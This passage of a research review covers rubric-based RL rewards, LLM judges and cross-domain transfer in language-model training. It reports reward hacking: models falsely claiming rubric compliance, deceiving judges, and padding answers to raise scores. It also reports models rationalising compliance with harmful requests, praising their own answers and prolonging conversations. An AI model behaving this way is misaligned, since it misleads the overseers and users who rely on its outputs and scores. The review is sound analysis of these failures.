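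Other tricks are harder to recognise. According to *OPD Before RL* (2026), models can learn to claim that their answers are correct or satisfy the rubric, and judges sometimes reward the claim. In one model's training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could not distinguish between them. The remedy was to regrade suspicious answers and require the judge to quote the text that met each criterion. Moonshot added a similar check for false claims of compliance when training Kimi K2.

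Training with a stronger judge can also teach a model more effective tricks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used them to train other models. When the small judges graded without reasoning first, the models' rewards rose while their scores from the larger judge fell, as in Gao's experiments with reward models. Giving these judges rubrics did not solve the problem. When the small judges reasoned before grading, the models' scores from the larger judge rose too, so the training appeared to have worked.

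But the models had learned to write responses that deceived both judges. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above much stronger models. R1's chat scores came partly from an earlier version of Arena-Hard, so a high score on that test is weak evidence of better writing unless people also read the answers.

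Judges also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. Some judges showed no bias on some tests. On HealthBench, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias without eliminating it.

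Hiding the author's name helps much less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and each ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote the answers removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favour their own writing style rather than their own name. This is a serious problem for rankings of different models. It may matter less in RL, where all the answers in a group come from the same model, though training could still push that model towards the judge's style.

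Another option is to remove the judge from training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a model extract keywords from good reference answers and write small programs to check properties such as length and format. During RL, programs scored each answer on these features. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.8 on five tests of open-ended requests, compared with 37.2 for one trained with a rubric and a judge. The gain is modest, and LLM judges graded some of the tests. The method also rewards resemblance to the reference answers, so it might penalise an original essay that uses none of the expected words.

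### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even if a judge applies a rubric perfectly, the rubric may leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this problem from the judge's mistakes. They trained some models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and others with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' marks.

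GPT-4o-mini made more grading mistakes as training went on. In medicine, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met at the start of training, and 65% later. Its most common mistake was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, removed much of the problem, and the share of rejected marks stayed between 15% and 21%.

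However, it did not ensure better answers. The three models compared answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

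The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. So adding material was usually the easiest way to raise the score.

Adding up marks for separate criteria seems to encourage longer answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, compared a weighted sum of such marks with a single overall grade. The sum produced a higher score on the hardest HealthBench questions, 56.2 against 50.5, but answers grew to about twice the length. One possible reason is that an overall grade stops rising once an answer is good enough, while a sum rises with every further criterion the answer meets.

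*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a more severe version of the problem. After RL on a weighted sum, a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had written and agreed on, which mostly concern whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

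A test on the untrained model's answers points to the weighted sum as a cause of the decline. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone did not explain the decline, since cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same.

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, one group could contain the right dose and the pitfall, and the other could contain the explanation and the note about severity. Answer A would keep its reward of 0.66, but answer B, which gives no dose, would fall to 0.34. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as advice that delays urgent care.

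With this change, the model's ordinary HealthBench score rose, and its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Asking the judge for a single grade based on the whole list recovered a similar share of the loss, nearly 40%. Training the model to imitate good answers to the same questions, without any RL, raised the score above the untrained model's.

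The damage also depended on the subject. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both picked the untrained model's answers in medicine, but in writing both almost always picked the trained model's. In science, one judge nearly always picked the trained model's answers and the other usually picked the untrained model's. Disagreement this large makes it risky to measure quality with a single judge.

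Both studies that found a decline used models to assess the final answers, even where physicians had written the criteria. Studies in which experts read the answers have been more favourable. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes training Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations. In a blind comparison of 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of their ratings. Rubric rewards can therefore produce improvements that experts recognise, but a rising rubric score is not enough to show such an improvement. The studies used different models, rubrics and judges, so it is unclear which of these explains their different results.

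## Training on one subject and testing on others

Rubrics let developers train a model directly on medical advice or fiction. To find out which skills carry over without direct training, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. Two large studies did this in 2025. One found that gains from RL are mostly limited to subjects close to the training subject, but the other found that gains carry over more widely, provided the model learns by RL and not by imitating worked solutions.

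### Eighteen models and three controlled runs

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" questions about medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on subjects included in a model's RL training and fell by an average of 3.19 points on other subjects.

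Eight of the 18 models got worse even on subjects they had trained on, and six got better on other subjects. Two programming models from the same family account for the whole average gain on trained subjects. Without them, that gain becomes a loss of 0.2 points, and the gap between trained and other subjects narrows from about 6 points to 3.4. One of the two scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of easy programming tasks, before RL and 76.8% afterwards. A model built for programming is very unlikely to have been that bad at it, so RL may mainly have taught it to present its code in a format the test could process.

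The 18 models also differed in their data, algorithms and starting points. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from R1's solutions. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems from a single area, and a program scored each answer 1 or 0. The table gives accuracy on six of the 16 tests, in per cent:

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | BigCodeBench (code) | PubMedQA (medicine) | MedQA (medicine) | FinBench (finance) |
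|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.9 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 61.6 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.9 | 63.6 | 23.3 | 44.7 |
| Code | 29.6 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 66.2 | 22.2 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge questions | 32.3 | 18.3 | 10.0 | 63.6 | 22.1 | 41.4 |

Mathematics training raised the combined mathematics score by 3.1 points and lowered the combined score on all other tests by 1.8. No copy significantly improved its combined score on tests outside the area it was trained on.

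The gap between mathematics and other subjects grew during training. In a longer run on mathematics, the gain on mathematics tests rose from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 points to 1.5. Most of the change came during the first pass through the data, which took about 600 steps. The gap widened mainly because the model kept getting better at mathematics, while its losses elsewhere stayed small.

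The result was different for another starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on other subjects after the same kind of training. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Guessing would score roughly 20%, so the model had probably learned to give its answers properly rather than learned any medicine.

### Structured and unstructured reasoning

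Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on the kind of reasoning a task needs. They call reasoning "structured" when it follows fixed logical steps in precise notation, as in mathematics and code. "Unstructured" reasoning relies on wider knowledge and involves ambiguity or conflicting evidence, as in interpreting a long contract.

To check this division, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 questions, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning, setting up the problem, calculating or checking. They compared the mix of steps in different subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. Code therefore fits the division well, but mathematics is only somewhat closer to code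 than to knowledge questions.

Transfer among the 18 models went mostly in one direction. Those with RL on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge questions. Models trained on unstructured material gained 21.4 points on mathematics and 12.2 on code. Hu and colleagues suggest that practising unstructured reasoning also helps with structured reasoning because it contains the same components.

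There is little evidence for this suggestion. Both models trained with RL on finance got worse on most of the mathematics tests, but a model trained to follow instructions improved from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. In the controlled runs, the copy trained on knowledge questions improved significantly at mathematics, but by only 0.5 to 4.4 points on each test.

That copy also got worse at knowledge questions, even though its reward rose by 71% during training. Since training on 40,000 knowledge questions did not raise the knowledge scores, it is not surprising that training on mathematics problems didn't either. These tests may be a poor way to detect transfer because they depend partly on facts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters that doesn't know a drug's side effects can't work them out by reasoning carefully.

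### RL compared with imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Most had not improved in other areas, but it made a large difference whether a model was trained by RL or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model.

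To compare the models, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. It uses the average relative gain on a group of tests, ΔR:

ΔR = average of (score after training − score before) / score before

TI = 100 × (ΔR on the other tests) / (ΔR on mathematics)

Each model has one index for other reasoning, such as coding, science and planning, and another for tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions. For example, the RL version of a model called General-Reasoner has a score of 38.9 on the second index, and the SFT version has a score of −56.6. This means that for every 10% rise in mathematics scores, scores on the low-reasoning tests rose by 3.9% with RL and fell by 5.7% with SFT.

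The sign of the index is more informative than its size, which depends heavily on the choice of mathematics tests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions. This raised its score on MATH500, a standard test, from 77.8% to 95.1% and its score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 66.0%. These are relative gains of 22% and 349%, or 186% on average. Its relative gains on coding, science and general knowledge were 47%, 44% and 20%, an average of 37%. The index for other reasoning is therefore 100 × 37/186, or about 20. Without AIME, where the starting score was very low, it would be about 166.

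On the low-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models that Huan and colleagues listed had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. However, most of the SFT models had started from chat models that could already follow instructions, while the RL models had started from base models. A chat model has less room than a base model to improve on a test of following instructions, and more room to get worse.

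To address this problem, the researchers trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The other learned by SFT, imitating solutions that a larger model had written and a filter had checked for correct answers. Both methods improved mathematics scores. The gains from RL carried over to both other groups of tests, but SFT often lowered scores on the tests that need little reasoning.

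### Why RL may disturb a model less

Huan and colleagues then examined how much each method had changed the model. They reduced its internal activations to a few main dimensions and measured how far the average position had moved. For General-Reasoner, the shift on low-reasoning tasks was 64.8 after RL and 118.2 after SFT. RL also changed the models' choice of words less than SFT did. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL on the mathematics problems and 0.283 after SFT on them.

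One prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. RL had changed the ranking of 14 words or symbols in the answer, several of them relevant to the request, such as the brackets. SFT had changed 158. The SFT model had learned to reason at length about mathematics and did the same for the email, so the changes included several instances of "Wait" and other words typical of long reasoning, such as "Alternatively" and "check".

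A smaller shift does not always mean better transfer, though. S1.1, a 32-billion-parameter SFT model, shifted by only 7.5 on low-reasoning tasks, far less than the RL version of General-Reasoner, yet its transfer index was −36.8. Shifts in different base models may not be comparable, but the result is a reason not to treat the shift as a full explanation of transfer.

In a later version of their abstract, Huan and colleagues attribute the transfer to "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, whether by RL or by supervised learning. RL reinforces correct attempts that the model was already fairly likely to write, so small changes are enough. Imitating another model's solution may require large changes to wording that has nothing to do with the mathematics.

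Other experiments support this account. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, and that RL tends to find solutions with a small divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's lower forgetting mainly to on-policy data, not to the KL penalty or the method of calculating advantages. The controlled run on 47,000 problems fits this finding because it used no KL penalty.

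These explanations are mostly about forgetting. A model that keeps its old skills while learning mathematics shows transfer only if it also gets better at something else.

### Imitation that transfers after a dip

Ren and colleagues argue that many SFT models look narrow only because their training stopped too early. As in earlier work, one pass through 20,480 worked mathematics solutions made Qwen3-14B-Base much better at mathematics, but the model gained little on some other tests and got worse on others. When they continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science, following instructions and open-ended requests dipped and then recovered to above their starting levels.

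The model seems to have learned to imitate careful reasoning before it could reason effectively. Early in training, it wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions helped more than training once on a larger set. With the number of training steps and the batch size held equal, eight passes through about 2,560 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered the model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

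The researchers also replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiment on habits. Training the 14-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to these puzzles raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7% and its GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown involves no science and only simple arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general, such as a habit of checking and backtracking. But InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, improved by less than a point on either mathematics test.

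General habits can carry over to tasks where developers do not want them. After training on long mathematical reasoning, models complied with harmful requests more often. They justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes" in 67% of their responses, up from 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to work around obstacles and treated their own refusals the same way.

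SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests when both used the same base model, problems and number of updates, while results on general abilities were mixed. This shows that the advantage of RL over imitation depends on how long and how well developers train with each method. Because the two methods used different amounts of computing power and RL is sensitive to its settings, the comparison doesn't establish that SFT is better.

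### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from puzzles to much harder mathematics in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not been trained with RL. It could not solve the four kinds of grid puzzle they chose, so they first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek model and then trained it on the puzzles with RL. One version had ordinary RL, while another also received a small bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

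| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, 1 attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 20 percentage points, but its success rate on a single attempt rose by less than 2 points and stayed very low. On AIME, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. The starting model's attempts at the hard problems contained about three distinct reasoning steps on average, and after imitation they contained about 20. The model had therefore learned to reason at length from a teacher that was good at mathematics, and this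 may explain more of the transfer than the puzzles do.

Ordinary RL made the model calculate and check for longer, but also made it about 80% less likely to backtrack. That works better on puzzles where the first approach usually succeeds than on olympiad problems. The bonus restored backtracking, which Maniparambil and colleagues think accounts for the extra seven problems solved. The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, just 3 of its 24 correct attempts contained the patterns of trying and abandoning an idea that the researchers looked for.

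The earlier *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) also reports overall gains on mathematics tests after RL on logic puzzles alone, but slight losses in applied and computational mathematics.

### Which subjects benefit

Mathematics may be unusually easy to improve by training on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 problems each in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training raised the model's MATH500 score by 18 to 26 points. Training on logic raised the logic score by 77 points, but training on mathematics raised it by only 9 and science by 4.

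The researchers suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few logic problems in pretraining, so almost any RL could bring out its mathematical ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a similar pattern. RL on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables.

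Part of the improvement may again come from learning how to answer. Mathematics training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's GPQA score by 9 points, from about 10% to 19.6%. This counts as transfer in the results, but the model still scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Findings about particular pairs of subjects also conflict. Hu's mathematics-trained copy improved on several coding tests, but in one run in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics cut the coding score from 67.5% to 29.6%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped with all three other subjects, while training on those subjects left mathematics unchanged or slightly worse. Yang and colleagues found the reverse. The experiments used different models and data, so they don't support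 a general ranking of subjects.

### Unstructured questions with answer keys

Almost every test in these studies has an answer key or another automatic check. Hu's "unstructured" questions about law and medicine have fixed answers, as do most of Huan's tests that need little reasoning. In the rest of those tests, a program checks whether the model followed explicit instructions. Picking the right interpretation of a contract from a list doesn't show that a model can draft a good contract. The studies therefore measure transfer to new subjects but provide little evidence about work that no program can score.

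One exception is AlpacaEval, the set of open-ended requests, which Ren and colleagues scored with a reward model. Training on mathematics solutions with long reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.53 to 1.42. Training on only the final solutions, without the long reasoning, raised it further, to 2.11. The same happened with the other two models in the comparison. A base model hasn't been trained to answer requests, and clear worked solutions may teach it to do so whatever the subject. The gain is transfer, as far as a reward model can measure it, but better mathematical reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause.

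The controlled runs by Hu and colleagues may also underestimate transfer in larger models, because they used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. After training on the same mathematics solutions, Ren and colleagues found broad gains in a model with 14 billion parameters and almost none in one with 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size among the 18 existing models, but they could compare only four families, three of which had just two sizes.

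The controlled runs also do not show whether transfer is limited by a lack of open-ended prompts or by a lack of reward for good open-ended answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) addresses this by varying the prompts and the reward separately.

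## Exchanging prompts and rewards in one experiment

Comparisons between verifiable rewards and human preferences usually change the prompts as well as the reward. In training, models with verifiable rewards typically get mathematics problems, while those trained on preferences get everyday requests. If the preference-trained model is better at conversation, the cause could be the prompts or the reward model. Research teams also use different algorithms, starting models and amounts of data.

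In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, varied only the prompts and the reward, keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed. They mainly started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. Each run used the PPO algorithm, made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

The prompts came from three collections. The mathematics prompts were competition problems. The "web" prompts were questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering but also in business, economics and history. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong or help with a school science project. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics.

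A program checked the mathematics answers, and a small model compared the web answers with reference answers. In other runs, a reward model scored the answers without seeing any reference. The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order, so they differed only in the reward. A verifier can't score chat responses because chat requests have no reference answers, so the experiment covers five of the six possible combinations of prompts and rewards.

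### Five combinations

The table gives scores in per cent. The AIME score is an average over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. On the two chat tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the LLM judge compared the model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
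| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five runs improved performance in mathematics and code by similar amounts. The chat-trained model came within a point of the best MATH500 score, although its training included very little mathematics and no program checked its answers.

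The open-ended scores varied much more. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points. Replacing mathematics prompts with web prompts, while keeping a verifier, raised it by 5.2. Making both changes raised it by 17.9, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. This is probably because correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that would affect a reward model's score, while answers to a broader question can also differ in clarity and usefulness. Answers to chat prompts can differ even more in these ways.

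Training on a larger set of verifiable questions did not have the same effect. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 230,000 web questions with a verifier, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

### How much of the gain carries over

One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from training on a different kind of task by the gain from training on the task itself:

recovered share = (score after indirect training − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

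On AlpacaEval, mathematics training with a verifier (indirect training) recovered 45% of the gain from chat training with a reward model (direct training), calculated as (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3). On Arena-Hard it recovered 71%. In the other direction, chat training recovered 93% of the gain from mathematics training on MATH500 and 61% on AIME.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Yin and colleagues ran one of their mixed-prompt configurations twice with different random seeds, scoring 14.4 and 12.9 on AIME. If the chat-trained model had scored 1.5 points higher, its share on AIME would have been 83%.

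The share also depends on how long the direct training lasts. The model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 chat prompts, 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. Its score after 1,000 chat prompts was already higher than after the full run on 5,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics run had almost stopped improving, scoring 27.2 after five passes through the data and 29.9 after fifteen. Longer training of both kinds would therefore probably bring the share below 45%.

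The high share on MATH500 may partly reflect how easily Qwen models improve on that test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. The Qwen model may have seen the test during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could fill in the rest of 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%.

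Some of the improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model, looks genuine. On MATH500, chat training reduced the share of answers with reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%. Correct but badly formatted answers were already rare before training. Mathematics training and chat training each also raised the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2026, a competition held after the model's release, though the exam has only 30 problems.

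### Learning to answer at all

As in Ren's experiment with worked solutions, part of the open-ended gain may come from learning to answer requests. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's answers ran until they reached the length limit. After training on mathematics with a verifier, only 3.2% did. A judge would probably prefer finished answers, even if their advice was no better.

An older experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to imitate solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. When answers to general requests were compared with those of a copy trained on a broad set of instructions, the base model won 2.4% of the comparisons and the mathematics-trained model won 23.7%. Adjusting the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules, which taught it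 no new facts or reasoning, raised its win rate to a similar 24.4%. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

However, learning the form of an answer does not always raise the score. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6. The conversations came from a 2023 dataset, so the model may have learned to write worse answers than it otherwise could.

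Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct provides a better test because it already answers requests before the additional training. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, about 17% of the gain from chat training, which raised it to 35.1. On Arena-Hard, mathematics training raised the score from 26.0 to 27.2, about 6% of the gain from chat training, which raised it to 45.9.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found even less transfer. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 6,000 answers from a stronger model. They then gave copies of it the same number of RL steps on chat with a reward model, on mathematics with a verifier, or on an equal mixture of the two. One version answered directly, and another wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers also used WildBench, in which a judge compares answers to real user requests with GPT-4's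 on a scale from −100 to 100.

For the version that answered directly, mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 26.8 to 25.3, while chat training raised it to 46.7. Mathematics training raised the WildBench score from −10.6 to −7.4, and chat training raised it to 33.2. The next table shows the gain from mathematics training as a share of the gain from chat training in both studies.

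| Starting model | Already trained to answer requests? | Share on AlpacaEval 2 | Share on another chat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No | 45% | 71% (Arena-Hard) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No | 43% | 59% (Arena-Hard) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | 17% | 6% (Arena-Hard) |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation, answering directly | Yes | −8% | 7% (WildBench) |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation, reasoning first | Yes | −5% | About 0% (WildBench) |

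The models that could already answer were all Llama models, and those that could not were all Qwen models, so the table alone can't separate the two explanations. The scores during training help separate them because they come from a single Qwen model. By the fifth pass through the data, this model had probably learned to answer normally. From then until the end of training, training on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score by 2.7 points, which is 14% of the 18.8 points gained from training on chat. That share is close to the one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although the chat score rose unevenly and each figure comes from one run.

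Transfer from chat to mathematics may also be weaker in models that reason at length. When Bhaskar and colleagues had the model answer directly, chat training recovered 68% of the mathematics gain on MATH500. When the model reasoned first, mathematics training raised its score from 18.8 to 24.7, while chat training raised it only to 19.4, about 10% of that gain. Yin's experiment did not include models that reason before answering.

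### Whose preferences the scores reflect

As with DeepSeek-R1, the LLM judges behind Yin's open-ended scores may reward the same features as the reward model used in training. Runs with two smaller reward models scored about 54 on AlpacaEval, still far above any verifier run, and slightly higher than the original run on Arena-Hard. But all three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they may share its biases. When the researchers adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8.

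The researchers also replaced the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model then scored 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model 8.9. The ranking was the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Gemini did not judge the base model, so the exact recovered share is unknown. It would be 41% (8.9/21.9) if the base model scored zero, and lower if the base model scored above zero.

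Yin's study had no human raters. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small blind test in which people ranked three models' answers to 50 WildBench requests. When their chat-trained 8-billion-parameter model answered directly, it lost 60% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although LLM judges had ranked the smaller model higher on both AlpacaEval and WildBench. The version that reasoned first won 60% of its comparisons with the larger model, in agreement with the judges. With only 50 requests, chance could explain either result, but the disagreement between people and judges on the first comparison is a reason to be cautious about gains measured only by LLM judges.

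The same researchers found some less useful changes after chat training. The two versions became 18 and 23 percentage points more likely to end a response with an attempt to keep the user talking, such as an offer of further suggestions. They also became 11 and 22 points more likely to praise their own answers.

Even with a perfect judge, these tests would provide little evidence about taste or strategy. Yin's models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered one message at a time. Recommending affordable hotels also requires much less judgement than choosing a research project.

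### Combining verifiers and reward models

Developers who want a model to be good at both mathematics and conversation can train it with both kinds of reward. Yin and colleagues tried training on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, and on one kind after the other. When they used both rewards in the same run, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1.

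| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model, then mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

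In the mixed runs, the verifier seems to help with mathematics and hurt AlpacaEval. The mathematics gain could be chance, because a repeat of the run that used only the reward model scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. The loss on AlpacaEval is larger than the difference between the repeats. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, so their higher mathematics scores don't show that training in sequence is better. Their most informative result is the drop in AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2 when mathematics practice followed chat training.

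Mixing also worked fairly well for Bhaskar and colleagues. When the model answered directly, an equal mixture produced almost all of the mathematics gain, about half of the AlpacaEval gain and 90% of the WildBench gain.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger training programme at the chip company NVIDIA that began with RLHF and then used verifiers to train instruction following, mathematics and code in turn. The RLHF stage included no mathematics or programming prompts, but it raised an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME 2024 score from 83.8% to 86.4% and its score on recent programming problems from 56.7% to 67.3%. The researchers attribute these gains to less wordy and repetitive reasoning, which lets the model finish more solutions within the length limit. Later training on mathematics lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 86.3% to 84.0%.

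NVIDIA left mathematics out of RLHF because including it in early experiments had lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2%. Yin's reward model, by contrast, worked almost as well as a verifier on mathematics prompts. NVIDIA's model was already solving more than 70% of AIME 2025 problems before RL, so its mistakes may have been harder for a reward model to detect.

RLHF also had a cost. The reasoning model's score on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. A verifier could correct this, but on its own it would ignore the quality of the writing. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two:

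r = 1 + sigmoid(s) if the answer follows the instructions, and r = 0 otherwise

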